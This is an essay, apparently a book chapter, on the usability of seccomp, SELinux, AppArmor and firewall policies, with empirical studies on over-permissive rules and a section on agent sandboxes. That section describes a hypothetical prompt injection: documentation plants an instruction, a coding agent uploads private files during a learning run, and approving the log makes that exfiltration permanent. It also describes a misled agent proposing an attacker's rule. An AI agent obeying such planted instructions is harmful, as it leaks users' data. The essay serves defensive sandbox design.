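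Whether a filter works can also depend on what the program does before loading it. In the blog post *seccomp unsafe at any speed* (2022), an engineer describes writing a filter for the network tool arping. The first use of printf, C's standard function for printing text, makes a system call that later uses do not. The program worked in verbose mode because it printed something before loading the filter, but in normal mode the first printf came after loading, and the filter blocked that system call. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Seccomp Profiling with LLM Assistance for Container Security*, have language models write test programs so that traces cover more of these paths.

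Participants in the Bristol study also had trouble matching calls in the trace to lines of code. If you can't tell why a program makes a call, you can't tell whether it will need that call again, and the easy choice is to allow it. The arping engineer had the same difficulty years later. *AI solving problems* (2026) describes a program that seccomp occasionally killed for trying to open a file that none of the engineer's own code opened. The program was built from more than 200 packages. Because seccomp kills the whole process, the engineer had no record of which function had made the call, and running the program under a debugger meant allowing still more calls.

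A third cause was an understandable preference for filters that would not need maintenance. Even an expert's filter can break when a library changes. Kerrisk (2017), who maintained the Linux manual pages at the time, reports in *Seccomp implications for glibc wrapper function changes* that the C library's switch from open to openat broke a filter in his own demonstration code.

One defence is to allow every call that might be needed. Murray says NTPsec's list contains every call that any operating system, distribution or version has ever required. The arping engineer names 20 calls that a filter would have to allow just to let a program keep using connections it had already opened, because the C library may use any of several calls for the same operation.

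If a program currently uses only 2 of those 20 calls, the other 18 are excess permission, but they are not a misconfiguration when the author allowed them deliberately. Some of the extra calls in the Bristol study may have been allowed deliberately. Permission to start other programs is harder to explain as foresight, because a library update is unlikely to make a small program need it.

More surprisingly, only one participant checked arguments. In their earlier survey, Alhindi and Hallett found such checks in 82% of the Debian packages with filters and 79% of those in Fedora. Participants had only an hour, and those who wanted to avoid maintenance had a reason to keep their rules simple. The survey also overstates how many developers write these checks, because it counts packages, and many packages share code. Of Debian's 406 packages with filters, 97 were versions of the Firefox browser.

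Developers also copy filters from each other. Alhindi and Hallett found similar filter code in three small programs. Flatpak, a system for distributing Linux applications, took its denylist from an earlier project, which had drawn on another, according to a comment in Flatpak's code. The researchers noticed no faults in the copied code, but an omission in the original would spread to every copy, and a developer who copies a list may know even less than its author about why each call is there.

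The participant who did not finish used BPF code instead of libseccomp, as do about 60% of the Debian packages with filters and 24% of the Fedora ones. The developers who wrote those filters presumably also needed more than an hour.

### The filter that ChatGPT wrote

One of the six who finished had ChatGPT write his filter. The first version allowed everything by default, like changing "kill" to "allow" in rule 1 of the example above. Rules 2 to 4 would then have no effect, because the calls they permit would already be allowed. The program would run normally, so only a test that attempted a forbidden action would reveal that the filter blocked nothing.

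The later versions were still over-permissive. His final filter had both of the errors described above, since it allowed about 15 unnecessary calls and did not allow the program to exit. He also took longer than anyone else who finished, despite using ChatGPT.

*Playing in the Sandbox* does not name the model used in this session. Alhindi was recruiting participants in April 2024, so the session probably took place around that year. One man's session with a model from that period is poor evidence of how well a current coding agent would do.

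More recently, in June 2026, the arping engineer gave the problem of the unexplained file access to an AI coding agent. In less than four minutes, the agent traced the call to the C library's memory allocator, which sometimes reads a file to check a system setting. The agent advised against allowing file reads in general and proposed a rule that checks an argument. Under this rule, an attempt to open a file for reading would fail with an error, while an attempt to open one for writing would still kill the program. Making and testing the change took less than six more minutes.

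The new rule gives the program no new access. But the engineer was not entirely satisfied, because the program could now try to read any file, including the one that lists the machine's users, without being killed. The engineer wanted such an attempt to end the program, but knew of no way to make seccomp distinguish it from the harmless one.

This is an anecdote about one repair, and the agent had advantages that ChatGPT lacked in the study. It was fixing an existing filter with a strict default, it could run the program to test its change, and the engineer understood seccomp well enough to notice what was wrong with the result. When a language model has to write a whole policy in one attempt, it may still leave out the enforcement. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model this way in a different policy language. Of the policies that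 should have denied a request, the model got 62.5% wrong, in some cases by writing no active deny rule.

### What the developers wanted instead

Participants in a design exercise said they would prefer sandboxing that let them confine a single function and used simpler names for permissions. *Threadbox* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2025) reports that some had already approached the task function by function, and presents a tool that builds on this idea.

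It is natural for a programmer to think about filters one function at a time. A function that reads a settings file has an obvious purpose, and its author can probably say which system calls it needs. Seccomp does not fit this approach well, because a program can never loosen its filters. A strict filter loaded for one function would still apply after that function finished, when the rest of the program might need more system calls.

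The wish for simpler names also appears in published software. The developer of xwallpaper, a small program for setting desktop backgrounds, first used Pledge, a simpler OpenBSD system that sorts system calls into named groups and mostly can't distinguish between individual calls. Seccomp can, but for the Linux version the developer used it to recreate the Pledge groups, writing out the calls in each group as rules, including 69 calls from a single group.

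Alhindi and Hallett conclude, with some justification, that seccomp is too flexible. A developer writing a filter has to choose a default action, decide when to load the filter, choose between a library and raw BPF, and decide whether to check arguments. Seven experienced people faced these choices, and the six who finished produced six different filters. ChatGPT's first attempt mistakenly used "allow" as the default, which would have been impossible in a language that always refused unlisted calls.

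But flexibility explains the other errors less well. Checking arguments is the most expressive thing a seccomp filter can do, and only one participant did it. The participants who allowed too many calls or forgot the exit path made mistakes in a much simpler task, listing the calls the program would make. They found this hard because a C program's text does not show which system calls it will make. Removing argument checks from seccomp would not reduce this obscurity. Grouping calls under familiar names might, although it would also make the language less expressive.

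The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate these explanations. If another seven developers had confined the same program with Pledge, we could see which mistakes they avoided. They might still have allowed a group of system calls that the program did not need, and one such group can contain dozens of calls.

Arping has both a seccomp filter and a Pledge policy. The filter allows only nine system calls and checks the arguments of several, and Alhindi and Hallett judge it stricter than the Pledge policy. Yet the engineer who wrote it argues that nobody can use seccomp correctly and that Pledge is the better design. For example, the seccomp filter can stop arping from reading its own standard output, but the engineer doubts that allowing this would ever cause a security problem.

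## How users build SELinux and AppArmor policies

The developers in the Bristol study had trouble listing the system calls that a 115-line program would make. Someone who confines a web browser with SELinux or AppArmor needs a much longer list of files and connections, for a program that somebody else wrote. Both systems therefore offer a learning mode, in which a tool records what the program does as it runs and proposes rules that allow those actions.

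### Learning mode step by step

In AppArmor, the process has four steps:

1. The user puts the program in "complain mode" and uses it normally. As *The RAppArmor Package* (2013) explains, AppArmor then logs every violation of the policy and blocks none of them.
2. A tool reads the log and turns the violations into proposed rules, such as permission to read a particular settings file.
3. The user allows or denies each proposal.
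4. The user switches the policy to enforcing mode, and AppArmor begins to block whatever the rules do not allow.

SELinux users can similarly generate rules with audit2allow, which uses the denied operations in SELinux's log. *Machine Learning-Based Security Policy Analysis* (2025) lists it among current SELinux tools. Users reviewing its rules also have to know which files carry each label.

Step 3 requires the most judgement. Karl MacMillan argued that the hard part of understanding either system's policies is knowing what access should be allowed (quoted in Wagner, 2007, in the mailing-list thread *Re: AppArmor FAQ*). Learning mode shows users what a program did, but they still have to work out what it should be able to do.

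### A trial with 39 people

Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011), in *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, tested how well people could make these decisions. A recruitment notice (Schreuders, 2009) advertised sessions for early September 2009. Most participants came from an Australian university's IT courses, a Linux user group and a security association, and some managed Linux systems or provided security services for a living. Of the 46 who started, 39 finished.

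Each participant used SELinux, AppArmor and the researchers' own system, FBAC-LSM, in random order. They watched videos explaining and demonstrating each system, then had about an hour to confine two programs with it:

- The Opera web browser had to be able to browse the web, chat and download files.
- KSirtet, a game like Tetris, only had to work as a game. The researchers had turned it into a simulated Trojan horse, a program that hides harmful behaviour behind a useful function. Participants knew that it came from an unauthenticated website and that their policies should stop the programs from acting maliciously.

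In FBAC-LSM, the user builds a policy around the program's purpose by choosing ready-made sets of permissions called functionalities, such as "Web Browser" or "Game", and filling in details like the download folder. The tool suggests functionalities by inspecting the program's files, without running it, for clues such as the software libraries it uses and the menu category of its icon (Schreuders, Payne and McGill, 2013, *The Functionality-based Application Confinement Model*). FBAC-LSM also has a learning mode, but only for filling gaps.

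After each session, the researchers replaced the two programs with a tester that attempted the same kinds of access as the Trojan horse. It tried 23 sensitive actions under the browser's policy and 29 under the game's. The overall risk score is the number of actions that succeeded, out of 52.

| | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score (SUS, 0 to 100) | 34.6 | 54.9 | 70.2 |
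| Browser: no policy | 21 of 31 | 3 of 38 | 4 of 39 |
| Browser: policy not enforced | 3 of 31 | 10 of 38 | 0 of 39 |
| Browser: policy enforced | 7 of 31 (23%) | 25 of 38 (66%) | 35 of 39 (90%) |
| Browser: policy enforced and browser ran | 3 of 31 (10%) | 14 of 38 (37%) | 34 of 39 (87%) |
| Game: policy enforced | 2 of 9 (22%) | 27 of 38 (71%) | 32 of 39 (82%) |
| Overall risk score (0 to 52) | 43.0 | 30.3 | 14.3 |

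The usability scores come from the System Usability Scale (SUS), a ten-question survey. Under the guidelines that Schreuders and colleagues cite, a score below 50 is unacceptable and a score above 70 is at least passable. SELinux's score was therefore poor, and FBAC-LSM's was barely passable.

To complete the whole browser task, participants also had to write a policy that allowed chat in Opera. Even with FBAC-LSM, only 19 of 39 participants made an enforced policy that did so, compared with 8 of 38 with AppArmor and 1 of 31 with SELinux.

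### Policies that protected nothing

Many participants built a policy but never enforced it. SELinux's graphical tool produced an unenforced draft, and the user had to edit a file by hand and run a script to put it into effect. Some forgot the edit. Others disliked typing commands, so they stopped after doing what they could in the graphical tool, which left them without a working policy.

AppArmor's wizard left a policy unenforced if the user exited at the wrong point, and most users who did this probably didn't realize it. FBAC-LSM enforced new policies by default and showed their status in its main window. Every policy that participants made with it was enforced.

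This difference accounts for AppArmor's whole deficit in enforced policies. If the wizard had enforced every policy that participants created, AppArmor's rates would have been 92% for the browser (35 of 38) and 82% for the game (31 of 38), compared with 90% and 82% for FBAC-LSM. So AppArmor's rule language did not stop people from producing policies, although it may have affected their quality. Enforcing every created policy would have raised SELinux's browser rate only to 32%, because most of its users never created one.

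SELinux also caused the most severe failures. Seven virtual machines froze at startup with an SELinux message, apparently because the participants' own rules prevented the system from starting. The percentages exclude these machines and an eighth SELinux machine that crashed for unclear reasons. Counting all eight as failures lowers SELinux's success rate for the browser from 23% to 18%.

### When the program being watched is hostile

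The study's most important finding for AI agents is how much access users gave the game. Schreuders and colleagues report that, of the people who enforced an AppArmor policy, 68% gave the game unrestricted network access and 74% let it read the system's file of password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack.

These percentages need correcting because, as the paper's appendix shows, they cover all 38 AppArmor machines, including 11 with no enforced policy for the game. The game could read the password file on 28 machines. At most 11 of these had no enforced policy, so at least 17 of the 27 enforced policies (63%) allowed this access. By the same reasoning, at least 15 (56%) gave the game full network access.

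The paper compares AppArmor's 74% with 6% for FBAC-LSM, but the 6% covers only enforced policies. Across all machines, FBAC-LSM's figure was 23%. The comparison exaggerates the gap, though AppArmor did much worse on either basis.

Under AppArmor, the browser could read the password file on 13 machines. The same number had no enforced browser policy, so probably none of the 25 enforced browser policies allowed it. Yet the same people, using the same tool, let the game read the file. The browser did not try to open the file during the learning run, so AppArmor did not propose a rule allowing it. The game did try, so AppArmor listed the request for approval.

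If a program is benign, the learning run records only some or all of the operations it needs, so approving everything is fairly safe. If the program is hostile, the run also records harmful operations. The user then has to separate these from the needed ones one rule at a time, and a user who could do that reliably would have much less need for a learning mode.

Even a fairly careful user will make mistakes when H is large. Suppose a hostile program attempts 29 harmful operations, and the user has a 90% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance of catching all of them is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. On average, the user would approve about three, and even one can be enough to cause harm. For example, a program that can read the password hashes and has network access can send them to someone else.

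Many participants were not that careful. Some clicked "Allow" as fast as they could, which appears to explain why AppArmor took the least time, averaging 29 minutes against 40 for FBAC-LSM and 45 for SELinux. Several relied heavily on AppArmor's severity ratings for its proposals, but many found the ratings ambiguous, and some proposals had none. The people who noticed nothing suspicious included doctoral students in computing, security professionals and Linux administrators.

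Clicking "Allow" every time was a sensible way to confine Opera. The browser would not run under 11 of its 25 enforced AppArmor policies, and Schreuders and colleagues observed that a number of participants had denied access that the programs needed. A user who responds by denying less access will be less safe when a program turns out to be hostile.

The learning run is also dangerous because the program usually runs unconfined while the tool records it, so a real Trojan horse could do its damage before the policy exists. The risk scores don't include this danger. Users can instead keep enforcement on and add permissions as the program fails, but an incomplete policy often makes the program quit, and building a working one can take a very large number of attempts. The researchers encouraged participants to use this safer method, but few did, and the more experienced users they saw try it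 still failed to restrict the game's malicious activity.

A commenter on the Linux news site LWN (2006) raised this objection before the study, pointing out that once an email program starts fetching mail, its user can't know whether someone is already attacking it. Rules learned at that point could give the attacker a permanent way in. This applies even to programs that aren't malicious, if they handle input from strangers.

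FBAC-LSM users also approved too much, but with less serious results. Half of their 32 enforced game policies allowed outgoing connections, which the game did not need. The tool had suggested both "Game" and "Network Game", and many users probably accepted both. But neither functionality needed to include the password file, and the Trojan horse could not add it by requesting access. The tool bases its suggestions partly on a program's libraries and menu category, so a hostile developer might influence them. The user would then see a suggestion such as "Email Client" for a game, which is easier to question than one file name among dozens.

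### AppArmor's tighter browser policies

FBAC-LSM did worse than AppArmor in one comparison. Among the 23 people who enforced a browser policy with both systems, FBAC-LSM's policies allowed an average of 7.83 of the 23 sensitive actions, compared with 4.65 for AppArmor's. A rule list built from one program's behaviour can fit that program more closely than a general category can.

Part of AppArmor's advantage came from policies that stopped Opera from running. Only 57% of the AppArmor policies let the browser run, compared with 96% for FBAC-LSM. A policy's score improved with every sensitive action it blocked, even if it also blocked the browser. The researchers did not report a separate score for the AppArmor policies under which Opera worked, so we can't tell how much of the advantage would remain without the others.

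The rest of the gap came from the researchers' own "Web Browser" functionality, which allowed very broad network access to support an old form of file transfer and mistakenly gave access to the private files of another browser, Firefox. Participants who chose it got both excess permissions without making any mistake themselves. On 38 of the 39 FBAC-LSM machines, Opera could read the Firefox file that the tester tried to access. The researchers could fix this error for everyone by correcting the functionality once.

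### How much weight the study can bear

The researchers compared their own system, FBAC-LSM, with two competitors. They took some sensible precautions against bias, such as not telling participants who had made FBAC-LSM, and a four-person pilot found no sign of bias in the materials. But the researchers chose the tasks, made the instruction videos and decided which actions counted as sensitive.

The choice of programs may also have favoured FBAC-LSM in the trial. In their 2013 paper, Schreuders and colleagues analysed 102 applications to show that functionalities suit real software, and found that only four needed permissions beyond those the functionalities provided. The 102 included Opera and KSirtet, which were also used in the trial. If the researchers analysed these two programs before the trial, they already knew that FBAC-LSM's functionalities would fit them. FBAC-LSM might have done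 less well with programs they hadn't studied.

The SELinux results for the game, KSirtet, are almost worthless as a comparison. Fedora, the Linux distribution used for SELinux, already had rules for KSirtet, and these conflicted with the new policies of 22 participants. Other participants' machines would not start, which left only nine people with usable results. The paper does not state how many people the overall risk scores cover, but its test statistic is too large to come from fewer than 19 people. The scores therefore seem to include some people affected by the conflict, which would count a fault in the test machine against SELinux.

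That fault is still good evidence that SELinux was hard to understand in 2009, even for people who study access control. SELinux reported the conflict, but in output so obscure that the researchers missed it while preparing the machines and again in the pilot, and most participants missed it too. The rules already in place gave no protection against any of the threats tested.

The participants were also not typical SELinux users. Most people never write an SELinux policy because their distribution supplies one, but the study was designed to test unfamiliar programs that have no policy. A supplied policy still takes work if it doesn't match the machine. *TOMOYO Linux* (2026), which presents a competing system, cites a guideline from the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which reports from user tests that applying SELinux to a web server took a lot of work. The paper adds that administrators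 had to understand an enormous policy to adapt the standard one.

The study can't isolate the effect of the policy language, because the three systems also differed in their tools, defaults and maturity. The comparison between the browser and the game under AppArmor is more reliable, because the users, tool and language were the same for both programs and the researchers had no stake in which did worse. The programs differed in other ways, but only the game requested access to the password file, which is enough to explain why only its policies allowed that access.

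In *Towards usable application-oriented access controls*, Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2012) examined comments from the same participants to find out why they had rated the systems as they did. They identified factors that affect the usability of such systems and proposed changes to all three systems, including their own, FBAC-LSM. According to the 2013 paper's summary, the comments confirmed that functionalities had made FBAC-LSM easier to use. The comments explain the ratings better than they explain the security failures, since a participant who did not notice the Trojan horse could hardly comment on it.

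### What has changed since 2009

SELinux has become more common despite its poor score. SUSE now includes it by default in the ready-made images of one of its server systems. openSUSE, the distribution that participants used for AppArmor, made SELinux the default for new installations of its Tumbleweed edition in February 2025.

This trend does not contradict the study, because a distribution's developers can write a good SELinux policy even if its users can't. Little evidence suggests that writing one has become easy. *Machine Learning-Based Security Policy Analysis* still calls the complexity of SELinux's language a significant challenge. In a discussion at LWN (2025), one reader agreed that most people find SELinux policies hard to write and audit, and another reported making AppArmor policies within a few minutes. These are only two readers' impressions, but they match the order of the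 2009 scores.

### Learning the rules for an agent

Developers of agent sandboxes have adopted learning mode too. *Greywall*, a sandbox for Linux and macOS, can trace which files a coding agent uses and generate a configuration from the result. *Coding agent governance*, the guide to another tool, recommends starting with a mode that logs without blocking for the first run, while the user learns what the agent needs. *Don't let AI coding agents inherit your trust*, by the consultancy Eficode, recommends tracing an agent's real access patterns instead of guessing.

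Recording what an agent does is a better basis for a policy than guessing what it needs, if the agent behaves well during the recording. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox for agents, assumes that the agent may misbehave. An agent installs packages, reads downloaded files and runs commands it has just generated, and an attacker may have influenced any of these.

A non-malicious agent can therefore produce the same kind of recording as a Trojan horse. Suppose a developer records an agent while it works on a project whose documentation contains a planted instruction to upload some private files. The agent follows the instruction, and the upload succeeds because learning mode blocks nothing. The log lists the file reads and the connection to an outside server among hundreds of legitimate actions, all under the same program's name. If the developer approves the list, the agent will be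 able to repeat the upload in every later session, even after someone removes the instruction.

The developer can reduce this risk by recording the agent on a disposable machine with trusted files and fake credentials. But a recording of a few safe tasks will miss permissions that later tasks require. Recording real work for longer would capture more of these permissions, but the recording would also be more likely to include an attack.

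NVIDIA's OpenShell, another agent sandbox, avoids the unprotected learning run by keeping enforcement on. According to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, when OpenShell refuses a network request, the agent can propose a narrow new rule, which a developer approves or rejects from outside the sandbox. However, a misled agent can propose the rule that an attacker wants, so the developer still has to recognise a harmful request, as the participants confining the game had to.

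FBAC-LSM avoids this by basing permissions on what the user wants done. But no single functionality describes a coding agent, so the developer would have to choose permissions for each task before the agent reads anything that might mislead it.

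## Whether larger rule sets contain more errors

Participants in laboratory trials confine one or two programs in about an hour. Professionals have more time and more reason to be careful, but they may maintain thousands of rules, many of which their predecessors wrote. If policies accumulate errors as they grow, an expressive language has a hidden drawback, because it lets people keep adding finer rules.

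Researchers have collected enough working policies to check whether larger rule sets contain more errors for two kinds of policy, company firewall rule sets and the SELinux policies on Android phones.

### Errors in company firewalls

A firewall applies a list of rules about which traffic may cross between networks. A typical rule names a source, a destination and a service, such as email. The egress rules of an agent's sandbox do much the same job for one machine or program. People have been writing firewall rules for far longer, so firewalls provide an early record of errors in such rules.

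Companies keep their firewall rules private, but Avishai Wool of Tel Aviv University could study them because he had co-founded a company that sells software for auditing them. For *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004), he examined 37 rule sets from 2000 and 2001, all written for Check Point's FireWall-1. They came from organisations willing to pay for an audit, so the sample may lean towards badly configured firewalls.

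Wool did not know what each company wanted its firewall to allow, so he could not count misconfigurations in the strict sense. Instead, he checked each rule set, as an outside auditor would, for 12 kinds of violation of well-established guidelines, such as letting any service in from outside. He counted each kind only once per rule set, no matter how many rules were at fault.

Nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the rule sets, and only one rule set had just a single error.

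To compare these counts with complexity, Wool needed a number for complexity. He used this formula:

RC = rules + objects + i(i − 1)/2

The objects are the named machines and groups of addresses that the rules refer to, and i is the number of network connections, or interfaces, on the firewall. The last term counts the pairs of interfaces between which traffic can pass. The best-fit line for his data was errors ≈ ln(RC) + 1.5.

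Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the analysis with 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, looking for 36 kinds of error. Thirty of the rule sets came from a second product, Cisco's PIX. He thought the old formula gave too little weight to interfaces, so for Check Point firewalls he replaced it with FC = rules × interfaces + objects. The new line was errors ≈ 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10.

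The table applies both formulas to the smallest rule set in the 2004 study and to an invented large one.

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, objects, interfaces | 5, 24, 2 | 500, 4,000, 10 |
| RC (2004) | 5 + 24 + 1 = 30 | 500 + 4,000 + 45 = 4,545 |
| Expected errors, out of 12 | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| FC (2010) | 5 × 2 + 24 = 34 | 500 × 10 + 4,000 = 9,000 |
| Expected errors, out of 36 | 2.3 | 21.6 |

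Both studies therefore suggest that larger rule sets contain more errors, although individual firewalls vary a great deal. At an FC of 1,000, the 2010 study's line gives about 14 errors, with a one-standard-deviation band from about 8 to 21. In the 2004 study, every rule set with three errors or fewer had an RC below 100, but two others with an RC below 100 had at least six errors each.

Outbound errors are the most relevant to agent sandboxes, where the untrusted party is already inside and protection depends mostly on the outbound rules. More than 80% of the firewalls in the later study let over 256 addresses send email directly to the outside, and more than 60% allowed outbound peer-to-peer file sharing. The most worrying inbound error, which exposed Microsoft's file-sharing services, appeared in 42%. These outbound errors were probably more common because companies buy firewalls mainly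 to keep outsiders out.

The comparison has limits. These firewalls are more than twenty years old, and a company may give its staff broad internet access on purpose. An agent's egress list can also be much shorter than a firewall's rule set.

### Errors per policy and errors per rule

Larger rule sets would contain more errors even if complexity had no effect on the people writing them. Suppose that everyone writes each rule with equal care, so that every rule in every company has a 1% chance of containing a given kind of error, independently of the others. A set of 5 rules then has a 4.9% chance of containing that error, and a set of 500 has a 99.3% chance. If there are 36 kinds of error, each with the same 1% chance per rule, we would expect to find about 1.8 kinds in the small set and 35.8 in the large one.

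Someone deciding whether to trust a sandbox should care about errors per policy, since an agent may need only one opening. Wool makes the same point about attackers, arguing that once they can get in, the number of rules that let them in matters less. But finding out whether complexity makes people worse at writing rules requires errors per rule. Wool's data can't provide that, because a firewall with ten rules allowing any service scores the same as a firewall with one.

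Some of the error definitions also favour small networks. *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009), the longer technical version of the later study, lists all 36. Seven of them apply only when a service can reach, or be used from, more than 256 addresses. A rule is more likely to exceed that number in a large company, however carefully its author wrote it.

The distinction affects Wool's main recommendation, which is to install a new firewall for a new part of the network instead of adding rules to the old one. Dividing the large rule set in the table into ten, each with 50 rules, 400 objects and 2 interfaces, would give each an FC of 500 and 11.6 expected errors, compared with 21.6 for the original. But the ten firewalls together would have 116 expected errors. Splitting may still be wise because an error in one small firewall exposes only the network behind it, though this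 benefit would exist even if small rule sets were no better written.

### How phone makers extended Android's policy

Android phones provide better evidence on errors per rule. They use SELinux with a base policy that Google maintains, and phone makers add rules for their own hardware and apps. Makers have to do this because, since Android 5.0, every process must run under enforced rules. Makers of virtual reality headsets also add their own rules, according to *Virtual Reality, Real Problems* (2025). Researchers can compare a maker's policy with Google's to see what the maker added.

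Reshetova, Bonazzi and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing SEAndroid Policies in the Wild*, examined the policies of eight Android 5.0 devices. Google's base policy had 4,096 allow rules. The makers' versions had between 4,972 and 15,921. A manual search found several recurring kinds of fault:

- Makers left resources under catch-all default labels, so a program that needed one resource gained access to unrelated ones.
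- They put many apps under one shared label, and each app received every permission that any of them needed. On one phone, such a label had more than 900 rules, compared with 46 in Google's policy.
- They left in rules that seemed to do nothing, including remnants of testing.
- They gave untrusted apps access to sensitive system information or to other apps' data.

Reshetova and colleagues found more mistakes in policies with more rules for untrusted apps, but they did not publish a count. They suspected that device makers were short of time and had accepted the rules that SELinux's audit2allow tool proposed.

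The published figures include a measure that adjusts for policy size, the number of allow rules per label. Google's policy had 12.0. Six of the eight devices had between 10.9 and 13.1, including one whose policy had more than three times as many rules as Google's. The other two had 14.8 and 18.7. Most makers had therefore kept the ratio about the same when they extended the policy, which suggests that a policy can grow a great deal without each part of it becoming looser.

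Lee, Enck and colleagues (2020), in *PolyScope*, provide figures from which we can work out a rate. Their tool looks for files and folders that a trusted program may use and a less trusted one may alter, then removes cases where the phone's other settings prevent an attack. These are the results for four phones running Android 9, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| | SELinux allow rules | Possible points of attack | Points per 1,000 rules |
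|---|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 3a | 191,556 | 927 | 4.8 |
| Huawei Mate 9 | 276,181 | 1,327 | 4.8 |
| Xiaomi Mix 2 | 282,650 | 1,979 | 7.0 |
| Samsung Galaxy S8 | 498,941 | 3,736 | 7.5 |

The number of errors per phone clearly rises with the size of the rule set, but the error rate per rule follows size less consistently. Samsung's rate is about 50% higher than Google's, while Huawei's is the same as Google's even though Huawei has 44% more rules. Huawei and Xiaomi have rule sets of nearly equal size but quite different error rates.

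On the same model of phone, however, the number of rules in Google's own policy doubled between Android 7 and Android 8, from 64,830 to 133,545, while the rate fell from 4.6 to 2.9 points per 1,000 rules. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the growth to a redesign in which Google divided the software that controls the hardware into many smaller parts, each with its own label. A policy can therefore become longer because its writers are drawing finer distinctions, which expressive languages are meant to allow.

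These rates are only rough, because the points of attack also depend on ordinary file permissions, which the rule counts leave out.

### How the error rate changed as Android developed

In *SEPAL*, a much larger survey that tracks device makers across several versions of Android, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021) collected 595,236 customised rules from the software of 774 phones and other devices from 72 makers. They trained a classifier on Google's rules and used it to flag rules that were probably risky or unnecessary.

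It flagged 7,111 rules, or about 1.2%. But one SELinux rule can cover whole groups of programs and files. When Yu and colleagues split the rules into single permissions, each allowing one kind of program to do one thing to one kind of object, more than 12% were suspect. The error rate for the same policies can therefore differ tenfold depending on what counts as a rule.

The share of suspect permissions did not simply rise and fall with the number of customised permissions. Between Android 5 and Android 6, the average number of customised permissions per device rose by only 4%, from 5,442 to 5,677, while the suspect share rose from 5.1% to 12.9%. It fell to 7.8% in Android 7, then reached 10.3% in Android 8 and 18% to 20% in Android 9.

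The makers who customised least had small policies with few errors in total but a high error rate. Among Android 8 devices, the ten makers with the highest shares of suspect permissions had only about 200 of them per device, roughly half the average of 415. Most of their suspect rules were identical to ones that better-known makers had used in earlier versions, so these makers had apparently copied old mistakes.

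The classifier judged each version against Google's policy for that version, which complicates the trend. When Google tightened its policy, a maker's old rule could become suspect without anyone changing it. Yu and colleagues think makers were struggling to keep up, and the survey found 393 cases of rules that Google had already withdrawn.

The classifier also made mistakes. The researchers checked 368 suspect permissions on one Huawei phone and confirmed that 283 (77%) were unnecessary and too broad, while 40 were false alarms and the rest could not be settled. Nearly half of the suspect permissions on that phone came from misuse of one attribute, which is a name for a group of labels. Someone had added an infrared service to the group for audio services, so it inherited all their permissions. The rules granting those permissions were Google's own and looked correct, so a reader could find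 the fault only by checking what belonged to the group.

### How many openings an attacker could use

An excess permission in one layer may have no effect because another layer blocks it. Hernandez, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *BigMAC*, measured how often this happens on two phones by tracing the routes through which an untrusted app might influence one privileged service. On a Samsung phone, SELinux's rules alone seemed to allow 99,448 routes, but 14,417 remained when the researchers also considered ordinary file permissions. On an LG phone, the number fell from 7,155 to 1,065, which was also a drop of about 85%.

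Even the remaining routes may be unusable. Hernandez and colleagues found that untrusted apps on the LG phone could contact a monitoring service they did not need, but the service ran its own check and rejected them.

Confirmed vulnerabilities are therefore rare compared with the thousands of suspect permissions. Lee and colleagues found two previously unknown kinds of vulnerability in phones from three makers, and Samsung confirmed one of them. Yu and colleagues reported suspect rules to seven makers, and four confirmed the findings. They also demonstrated two attacks, one of which needed a separate software flaw to get past another check.

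These numbers don't measure what fraction of excess permissions are dangerous, because nobody tested most of them. Lee and colleagues had no systematic way to make every program use every file it could reach, so they looked for vulnerabilities by hand. Google's policy has also contained errors. *Automated SELinux RBAC Policy Verification Using SMT* (2023) describes a publicly catalogued one in Android 11 that let system apps write to files that should have been off limits. The policy included more than 200 files of 100 to 200 lines each.

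### Whether complexity causes the errors

In a mailing-list message, Wool (2006) explained his correlation by saying that people can't grasp "the complexity of big firewall configs". This is plausible, but the age of rule sets could produce the same pattern. Mansmann, Göbel and Cheswick write in *Visual Analysis of Complex Firewall Configurations* that a firewall's rules often outlast several generations of administrators, who add new rules but rarely remove old ones for fear of unexpected consequences. An old rule set will then be both large and full of decisions that nobody remembers, whether or not its size confuses anyone.

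In Wool's first study, firewalls running on Sun computers had more errors than those on cheaper systems. He suggested that the Sun firewalls tended to have longer histories and more administrators. Rule sets from older versions of Check Point's software averaged 9.63 errors, compared with 7.17 for newer versions, which had safer default settings. He thought the gap would have been larger if companies that upgraded had not kept their old, insecure rules. In his later study, which left out errors that depended on those defaults, the software version made no significant difference to the number of errors.

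The comparison between Check Point and Cisco is relevant to whether an obscure language leads to more errors. Wool considered Cisco's language harder to learn. For example, leaving out the port number in a Cisco rule opens every port. Yet the Cisco firewalls had a median of 6 errors, compared with 14 for Check Point. At the same level of complexity, Cisco firewalls had about 5 fewer errors than Check Point firewalls.

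Wool suggests that the harder language encouraged administrators to keep their configurations small. That could explain why the Cisco rule sets were simpler, but not why they had fewer errors than Check Point rule sets of equal complexity. Perhaps the harder language attracted more skilled administrators, or the scores may not be comparable, since Wool measured Cisco's complexity differently, as the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50. The advantage also disappeared among the most complex Cisco firewalls, although there were only five of these.

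Artem Voronkov, of Karlstad University in Sweden, has studied a more specific way in which size might cause mistakes. In many firewalls, a rule higher in the list takes priority over those below it, so anyone adding a rule has to find the right place for it, as Voronkov's thesis, *Usable Firewall Rule Sets*, explains. A list of 5 rules has 10 pairs that might conflict, and a list of 500 has 124,750. If administrators have to keep these interactions in mind, errors per rule could well rise as the list grows.

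Voronkov and his colleagues interviewed system administrators about such problems and devised four measures of how usable a rule set is. Karlstad University's *Firewalls*, a news item about the work, reports a strong correlation between the measures and administrators' perceptions. This supports the idea that some rule sets are harder to understand than others. But perceived difficulty doesn't measure errors, and administrators might be more careful with a rule set they find difficult.

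Rule order also doesn't explain most of the errors Wool counted. A rule that lets any service in from outside is too broad wherever it appears in the list, and whoever writes it can see that without reading the other 499 rules. SELinux's allow rules have no order, yet makers still granted too much access.

A direct test would have similar administrators implement the same requirements in rule sets of different sizes, then count the faulty rules. Without such a test, the firewall studies indicate that a large rule set probably contains an opening, but they don't show whether making it smaller would remove the opening.

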